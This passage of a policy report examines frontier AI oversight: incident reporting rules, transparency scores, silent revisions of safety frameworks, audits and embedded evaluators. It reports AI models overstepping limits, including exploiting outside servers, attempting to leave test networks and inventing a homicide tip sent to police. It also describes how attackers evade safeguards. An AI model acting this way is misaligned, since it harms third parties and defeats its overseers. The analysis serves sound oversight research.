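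The break-in would clearly qualify, although it would probably not count in California. It would be classified differently if an attacker had planted hidden instructions for the model to enter the server, because the agencies treat such actions as instructed. The agencies also define near-misses, such as when a model tries to leave the practice network and a firewall happens to stop it. Notifying the government is one of the agencies' ten recommended practices, all of which are voluntary.

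### Risks from models used inside the company

California has a second confidential channel, for risks that have not yet caused an incident. Every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They may choose another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing.

Internal use matters because developers must publish a model report only when they release a model, yet an unreleased model may have access to systems that customers' chatbots can't reach. If it tampered with the company's code or tried to copy its own weights, outsiders would have nothing to examine.

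*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls frontier AI "security-critical", like aviation and civilian nuclear power. But it covers only incidents after deployment, so such a rule could have missed the visa applications, which happened during a company's own tests.

The summaries also have weaknesses. The developer writes them, and it has to summarise "any" assessment it makes, so the office learns little if the developer assesses little. The office can compare the summaries with the developer's published framework, but it cannot test the model.

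### Narrow definitions and late discovery

Anthropic disclosed another episode on 9 October. Staff had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and on 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The department's form flagged the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up.

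SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the false tip or the visa applications. Neither caused injury, and neither seems to have involved deceiving Anthropic. Haiku is also the smallest of Anthropic's model types, so its training may not have used enough computation for it to count as a frontier model.

Even the federal definition leaves some doubt about whether the tip counts. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model therefore broke no explicit rule by submitting a form. But the agencies' definition also covers "implicit" limits, which presumably include not inventing evidence in a murder case.

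Anthropic also disclosed that its models had exploited software flaws on outside servers, similar to the break-in described above. The authorities learned of these events largely because the company chose to look for and report them. OpenAI had published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in September, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). These disclosures go beyond what California requires, so a company could have chosen not to make them.

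Incidents can also be reported late. Anthropic detected the false tip in late September and told the police in early October, about eleven weeks after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic would probably still have met California's 15-day deadline, had it applied, because that deadline runs from discovery, and a shorter one would have saved a few days at most.

Deadlines that run from discovery also give developers an incentive to monitor their models less, because they will then find fewer incidents and owe fewer reports. To counter this, the federal practices recommend continuous monitoring and, as Hoefer notes, logs that are hard to tamper with. Anthropic took the blunter step of turning off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

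### Too many channels and too few readers

Suppose the server in the break-in belonged to an electricity company. The developer might have to report to the AI Office and would face the Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate disclosure. If the model had also deceived the developer, the developer might have to report to California too. The electricity company might separately have to report under a planned federal rule for critical infrastructure, which would allow 72 hours to report substantial cyber incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) described that timetable in July, but Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November.

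*CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, notes that a single cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. For AI incidents, some duplication could be useful because officials could check the developer's account against the victim's, but only if someone notices that both reports describe the same event.

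California has a partial remedy. Its Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting regime in place of compliance with the state's rules. The federal requirements would have to be at least as strict, and the voluntary practices do not meet that condition. Responsibilities within the industry are also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists further work on sharing information and on dividing responsibilities among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use this arrangement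 unclear.

Broader definitions would catch more warning signs, but officials would have more to read. GovAI, a research institute, recommends extending reporting to near-misses, according to Hoefer. A model under test might produce hundreds of these in a week, most of them trivial. The EU's evaluation unit is small and has to test models as well as read reports. Singer and colleagues write that California has yet to decide how to sort incident reports. An agreed severity scale would help, but the federal agencies leave developing one to future work.

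### Fear of liability and the example of aviation

The most useful incident report explains what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguard they had neglected. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A developer's lawyers will therefore tend to advise keeping the report short or arguing that the event did not meet the definition of a reportable incident.

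*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws lessons for AI from reporting systems in other industries. Aviation's is among the best known. American aircraft operators must immediately notify the federal accident investigator of crashes and certain serious incidents. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also report mistakes and close calls confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, except when they involve crimes or accidents.

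AI reporting lacks most of this. California and the EU send reports to public bodies that can pass them to an enforcer or impose penalties themselves. The Super Intelligence Force began by threatening companies, but it may since have changed its approach. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the blog of the software company Emergent and so a weak source, says that in November the Force urged federal agencies to limit liability for twelve months for companies that report voluntarily. If the article is right, this would bring federal practice closer to aviation's, though state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

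Aviation's anonymity would be harder to copy. A report of a pilot misreading an altitude could come from any of thousands of cockpits, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a distinctive incident could identify the developer even if the report omitted its name. Legal limits on how enforcers and courts may use a report would therefore do more than anonymity to encourage candour, but they would also make it harder to punish a careless developer.

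## How much the published documents reveal

Incident reports to governments are mostly confidential, so customers, journalists and independent researchers have to judge developers by what those developers publish. Researchers have found large gaps, both in studies that count the facts companies disclose about their models and in studies of the promises in safety frameworks and how companies change them.

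### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on their openness since 2023. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assesses 13 companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it has published enough information. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern how people use it and what happens after release.

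Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, agreed 89.4% of the time, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then correct their results or publish more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

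Companies disclose the least about their training data. On average, they earned 15% of the points for describing the size and make-up of their data and giving outsiders access to it. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for what goes into a model. SB 53 barely addresses these subjects. The EU requires a summary of training data, which covers part of what is missing on that subject, and Wan and colleagues expect the requirement to raise scores in future editions.

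The results on safety are more mixed:

| What the company published | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The kinds of risk it considered | 9 |
| Its measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| The thresholds at which it treats a risk as too high | 7 |
| The outside parties it hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
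| The code and prompts needed to repeat a risk test | 1 |
| How far its training data overlaps with its capability tests | 0 |

Most companies named the risks they were worried about, but few published the results of their tests for those risks. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, whereas bad risk results could help someone sue. The last row matters because a model that saw the test questions during training may remember the answers, and its score will then overstate its ability.

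The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall doesn't directly measure a loss of openness, because the researchers rewrote the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the others became stricter. The researchers also added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 did worse in 2025, though the test was harder that year.

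Facts that companies have stopped publishing are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named its cloud provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta stopped giving the number of chips it used, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped giving the size of its training data. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), shows that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Participation affects the scores, because companies that write their own reports often reveal things that no outside search would find.

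### What a high score can hide

A company earns a point for publishing a specific piece of information, whether or not it is true. The researchers work from public documents and the companies' own submissions, so a developer that invented its test results would score as well as one that reported them honestly.

A true disclosure can also be useless. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation". The researchers now ask which capabilities the company specifically trained for, but some points are still easy to earn. For example, a company can earn the point for energy use by explaining that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. All 13 companies earned points for publishing their terms of use and a log of changes to the model, and each of those points counts as much as the one for publishing risk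 test results.

The total is therefore a poor guide to how well outsiders can judge a model's dangers, and it doesn't reflect how dangerous the model is. IBM estimated that the final pre-training run for one of its Granite 3 models cost $2 million, so that model is far from the frontier. Developers of the most capable models have more to lose by being open. Google, for example, told the researchers that exact computation figures could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. This is a reasonable argument for withholding some technical details, but it hardly explains why a company would not say which outsiders had tested its model for risks.

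The index covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before SB 53 became law, so it provides a baseline but also cannot show the law's effect.

### Safety frameworks and their silent revisions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, says that the frameworks in which developers promise to manage severe risks are of uncertain effectiveness. The frameworks cover only some kinds of risk and, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, usually set no explicit numerical limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly chance of a fatal accident. Outsiders have done little to check whether developers keep to their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard audit exists.

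Most studies of the frameworks grade them at a single moment. The most thorough, by Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. But a company can revise its framework the day after a researcher grades it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, therefore collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks and asked whether a reader of only the developer's own account of a revision would learn what had changed.

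Seven of the twelve had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it, how strongly it binds the company, or the consequence of a test result. He then compared each material change with the developer's changelog or announcement. If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number that the account leaves out entirely, and *P* the number that it only partly identifies, then

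strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

A change falls under *P* if, for example, the company announces that it has "updated" its commitments on outside testing without revealing that it has weakened them. The strict rate, which includes these changes, was 64%, and the lenient rate, which excludes them, was 30%. Developers therefore clearly announced about 36 of every 100 material changes, hinted at 34 and left out 30. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Developers were less open about these. By the strict measure, they failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

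Zhu counted a revision as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, which pushes up the three-quarters figure. An AI model did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no other person coded them independently. Repeated runs of the same model mostly agreed, which shows that its coding was consistent but not that it was accurate. Some weakenings may be sensible, for instance when a company drops a test that turned out to measure nothing useful. Still, the gap between the strict and lenient rates shows how often companies mention a subject without explaining how they changed it.

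### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Nolan (2026) reported the case in Fortune, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which means OpenAI considered it capable enough to help cause significant harm through hacking.

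The framework calls for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, it said that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

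The two sides therefore interpreted the framework differently. The Midas Project argued that the "high" rating was enough to trigger the safeguards, so OpenAI had broken its framework whether or not the model was autonomous. Under OpenAI's interpretation, whether it had complied depended on tests that the company had chosen, run and interpreted itself. The Midas Project disputed those tests too, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

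OpenAI weakened its case by giving its narrower reading in a document released with the model, when it could have clarified the framework first. If a court decided that this explanation changed the framework rather than clarified it, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the new version and a justification. The statute's protection for reasonable statements made in good faith might not help much, because it covers what a company says about its compliance, and the central allegation was that OpenAI had failed to comply.

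The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The public could therefore see the promise, the accusation and the defence, but could not tell whether the office, which had the power to settle the matter, was investigating.

The Midas Project could make its comparison only because the framework and the risk rating were public. But the documents weren't enough to settle the argument. That also required a clearer rule and someone outside OpenAI who could test the model's autonomy.

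### How disclosure is supposed to change conduct

A hygiene grade on a restaurant's door can lead to a cleaner kitchen because diners see it, know that a C is bad, and can eat somewhere else. Similarly, disclosure about AI models can change a developer's behaviour only if someone reads the documents, understands them and can penalise the developer severely enough that it would rather change than accept the penalty.

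The information companies publish is hard to find because it is scattered across websites, technical papers and policy documents. For six companies that did not submit reports to the transparency index, Wan and colleagues searched the public record both themselves and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators, and it missed information that they had found for eight. An ordinary journalist or customer would miss more than these specialists, who had a checklist. AI agents could make such searches much cheaper for watchdog groups, although the researchers still had to discard material that only looked relevant.

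Understanding the documents is a bigger obstacle. A reader who learns that a model "did not reach the threshold" for biological risk needs to know how hard the testers tried and how close the result was. IBM was the only company in the index that published enough for an outsider to repeat a risk test. Frameworks can be just as hard to interpret, as the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. In their Carnegie study on implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make, more than a year after passing the law. They also think the state needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims.

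Customers can put pressure on developers by buying from someone else, and the index offers some evidence that this works. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products. But a hospital buying a model for its records department will worry mostly about mistakes and patient privacy, and has much less reason to switch suppliers over the risk that the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Customer pressure is therefore likely to be weakest for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

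This leaves much of the work to public authorities. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, insider tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) grades the same law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment.

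*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic. It acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of models it uses internally if nobody can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because a published report gives regulators a written record to use if its claims later prove false. That gives developers a good reason not to lie about something that will probably come out, such as a security failure that affects customers, but less reason to be honest about a test that nobody outside the company will ever repeat.

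A developer may also decide that it is cheaper not to disclose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes this argument about training-data laws, including California's AB 2013, a separate statute. A company that reveals it trained on copyrighted books may face an expensive lawsuit, while the civil penalty for failing to disclose them is at most $2,500 per violation. The companies with the most to hide therefore have the strongest reason to break the disclosure law.

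SB 53 is also meant to give legislators evidence for later laws. Singer and colleagues write that risks once considered hypothetical have become documented concerns, and mention models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. However, Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the statute did not cover the hack by OpenAI's model. Some of the most useful evidence from the law's first year therefore came from outside the reports it requires. Officials seem to want more evidence. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

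### Do disclosure duties make companies promise less?

Even when a developer faces consequences for breaking its promises, it can respond by weakening the promises instead of changing its conduct. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why this is tempting. OpenAI faced an accusation because it had tied particular safeguards to a particular risk category. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than a voluntary safety plan and honesty about following it.

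The high share of weakened commitments in Zhu's study fits this objection but doesn't prove it. Developers were publishing and revising frameworks well before SB 53, and may weaken them because of competition or because they have learned more about the risks. To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would have to compare revisions made before and after it took effect, and ideally also compare developers it covers with developers it doesn't. Only seven developers have issued more than one labelled version, so any such comparison would be shaky.

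Regulation can also lead a company to promise more. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, and Wan and colleagues connect this change to the EU's Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

A company might also separate its legal promises from its more ambitious ones. Since December 2025, Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. The reason for having two documents can be innocent, since one for regulators needs different language from one that explains a company's strategy. But a developer could also use two documents so that the one the state enforces contains only the promises that are easiest to keep. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would still limit what it could claim elsewhere.

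Defenders of disclosure reply that a company that weakens a published promise does so in public, where critics can object. That is true, but Zhu's results show how much critics depend on someone comparing the old and new texts line by line. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change but not to list what changed, so the company can justify a revision at length without mentioning the commitment it dropped.

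Zhu proposes that the law should require such a list. Producing one would take little effort, because ordinary word-processing software can mark every difference between two documents. Anthropic has published marked-up versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy for every revision since version 2.2. In the revision that Zhu checked in full, the mark-up showed all five material changes, while the company's other notes clearly identified only three.

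Readers also need the earlier versions to check the list. The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site where it hosts the document. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers had replaced a file with a changed text but kept the same address or version label. He had to retrieve fourteen of the files in his collection from the Internet Archive, and he could not find three versions that he knew had existed.

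## How an audit of a frontier developer works

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI based its defence on tests it had chosen, run and interpreted itself, so better record-keeping would not have settled the matter. An audit lets someone else check such tests. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done much of this work on frontier models, and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an audit involves.

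### One audit from scope to follow-up

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). The fear is that a model able to do researchers' work, including designing better AI, could lead to dangerous technology faster than anyone could prepare for it. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and published its assessment in May.

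METR's assessment covered only one section of the report, one kind of risk, and no model more capable than Opus 4.6. This narrow scope lets a small team finish the job, but it also means that the assessment provides no assurance about other matters, such as how well Anthropic protects its model weights. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

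An auditor also needs criteria. METR had no equivalent of accounting standards, so it asked whether Anthropic's reasoning was rigorous, whether the report gave adequate information, and what the company could do to reduce the risk. By these criteria, a report can fail even if its conclusion is true. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to compare a company with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, and to define their own measures as well as check those the company picked.

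Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR also used evidence from an earlier review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists that earlier evidence: five passages of the report under review that the public could not see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could also draw on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6.

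Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results.

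METR therefore agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate. The criticism matters more for the future, because a survey like this would provide just as little evidence about a more dangerous model.

METR published two versions of its review. One assessed the report as Anthropic first supplied it, and the other allowed for corrections that METR expected the company to make. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving a company a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. Publishing both versions lets readers see what changed after the company responded.

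METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys and promised another review if the final public report differed in ways that affected its opinion. It then reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

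### Auditing a model and auditing a company

Most outside testing has focused on a single model shortly before its release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through development. Outside teams assessed GPT-5 on abilities such as hacking, planning laboratory work and working independently for long periods. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the company's July 2026 testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol) for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developer does not share.

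Such a test can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. While only employees have access to it, a misaligned model might also interfere with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on procedures around the model, such as whether the developer's monitoring covers every copy in use and what staff do when it raises an alarm.

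An audit of an organisation covers its procedures for security, internal use of AI and safety decisions. The auditor would find out who can copy the weights and whether anyone would notice a theft. They would compare the list of AI agents at work in the company with the list of agents under monitoring. They would also check who approved a release, what test results the approvers had seen and whether anyone had objected. Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. An auditor could not detect this pressure by querying the model.

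An "abstraction error" is the mistake of treating one part as if it were the whole. For example, an auditor might show that the filters on a public chatbot reliably block help with biological weapons. But those filters offer no protection against employees who use a version without them, or against a thief who takes the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

METR began piloting an organisational approach in February 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. They also supplied non-public information about how they used AI agents internally. METR gave the companies private reports, then published one that they could not veto. It could also compare practices across the four rivals,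 which none of them could have done alone.

### What each kind of access allows

To test the claim that a model cannot materially help a novice build a biological weapon, an auditor needs a version without safeguards. If the auditor can only send queries to the safeguarded model and it refuses, the auditor cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has a filter that a cleverer question could get past.

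| Access | What an auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the product responds to ordinary users and to attackers | Whether a refusal comes from ignorance or from a filter |
| Model without safeguards | What the model can do for someone who defeats or removes its protections | How well those protections work in practice |
| Internals, such as weights and raw reasoning | Signs that the model is hiding an ability or recognises a test | How the company uses and supervises the model |
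| Documents and logs | How training went, which tests the company ran and which results it left out of its public report | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews | Doubts, disagreements and how closely people follow the written rules | Anything that staff do not know or will not discuss |

Each kind of access makes the others more useful. If a researcher mentions in an interview that a test went badly, the auditor knows which log to request. With access to the weights, the auditor could then train the model a little further to see whether an ability that seemed absent comes back.

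Giving an auditor access to secrets creates a security risk for the developer, because the auditor becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both episodes as near-misses and spent more on security.

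Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyse it and pass on only a summary, though the auditor would then have to trust that system.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for making such work routine. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier developers. The proposal defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. An assessment that uses only a public chatbot would not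 meet this definition.

The definition covers four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, including a model that pursues the wrong goal
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI.

These go well beyond the catastrophic risks in California's SB 53. But the plan is mainly for models whose weights stay private. Auditors of downloadable models can get access more easily, and they need to check quite different safeguards.

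Audits vary greatly in depth, so the proposal includes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicates how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

| Level | What the auditors do | How much confidence it gives | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Limited: the conclusion holds if the company's information is accurate | Baseline now for frontier AI in general |
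| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Greater, though auditors still take some things on trust | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Verify more claims directly, across the company's systems, processes and risks | High | Not yet feasible; pilots should begin with the leading companies |
| AAL-4 | Verify enough to exclude deception as well as error | Highest: auditors can rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible; pilots should follow those for AAL-3 |

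Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best practice when they wrote. Even the best audits then depended heavily on the developer's honesty. METR's later work at Anthropic, which drew on interviews and internal data over many weeks, looks closer to AAL-2, although METR has not graded it on this scale.

AAL-4 is much harder to reach because a deceptive company could give the auditor a doctored model or incomplete logs. To rule this out, an auditor would have to verify that the tested model is the one the company uses, that nobody has deleted inconvenient records, and that no data centre is running an undisclosed model. Checking all this without exposing the company's secrets requires technology that doesn't yet exist in usable form. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on it.

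The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, whether those findings are favorable or not. An AAL-4 audit might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer is reckless, and an AAL-1 audit of a careful developer might find nothing wrong. A company that advertised its "AAL-2 audit" without the conclusion would be telling customers only how thorough the audit was.

Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would gain from a rule that required more of them. The proposal's claims about demand therefore need close scrutiny, but it does not exaggerate what auditors can currently do. It also acknowledges that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them, and that costs rise with each level. If only some developers pay those costs, the careful ones put themselves at a disadvantage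 and the riskiest are not audited.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Even an auditor with excellent access can run only so many tests. Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts to get past the safeguard against biological weapons, and every attempt fails. Let p be the true chance that any one attempt succeeds. The chance that n attempts all fail is then

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest success rate that fits the result reasonably well, a statistician sets this equal to 5% and solves for p. The answer is very close to

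p ≈ 3 / n

For 300 failed attempts, this gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%. If the true success rate were any higher, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 failures in a row. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

If users of a popular product make a million attempts, a 1% success rate means 10,000 successes. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million failures in a row, which would be practical only with automated attacks.

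The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the team used 30 techniques and worded each in ten different ways, the ten versions would tend to fail together. In the worst case, the team has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 10%.

The average success rate in an auditor's sample of attacks is a poor guide to the risk from real attackers, who learn from refusals and need to find only one weakness. After a refusal, an attacker can change the wording, split the request into innocent-looking pieces or try another language. Suppose that one technique in a thousand reliably defeats the safeguard. An auditor who tries 300 different techniques has a 74% chance of finding none that work and reporting a clean result. A community of attackers who try 5,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. They can then share it, and everyone who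 copies it will succeed almost every time until the developer notices.

The developer can adapt as well, by blocking accounts and closing gaps. An audit of a safeguard should therefore also measure how long the developer takes to detect a successful attack and stop others from repeating it. A company that does this in an hour is much safer than one that takes a month, even if both passed the same 300 tests.

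### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same level of access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Both companies linked their plans to a White House accord in which developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

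Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". The company wants evaluators to see its confidential evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team's six members can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

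METR's first major report under these conditions examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October, by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

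METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate depended on the data used. Anthropic's own capabilities index gave 1.9, but including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Anthropic removed much of the support for this conclusion before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that the company had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could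 not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of what that evidence shows.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version available to METR. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but without METR's access nobody outside the company would have known how close to two its estimate was.

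OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a different arrangement on 16 November, with four assessors working on separate questions.

| Assessor and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment across the company | Internal tools, almost as for the company's own risk team | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
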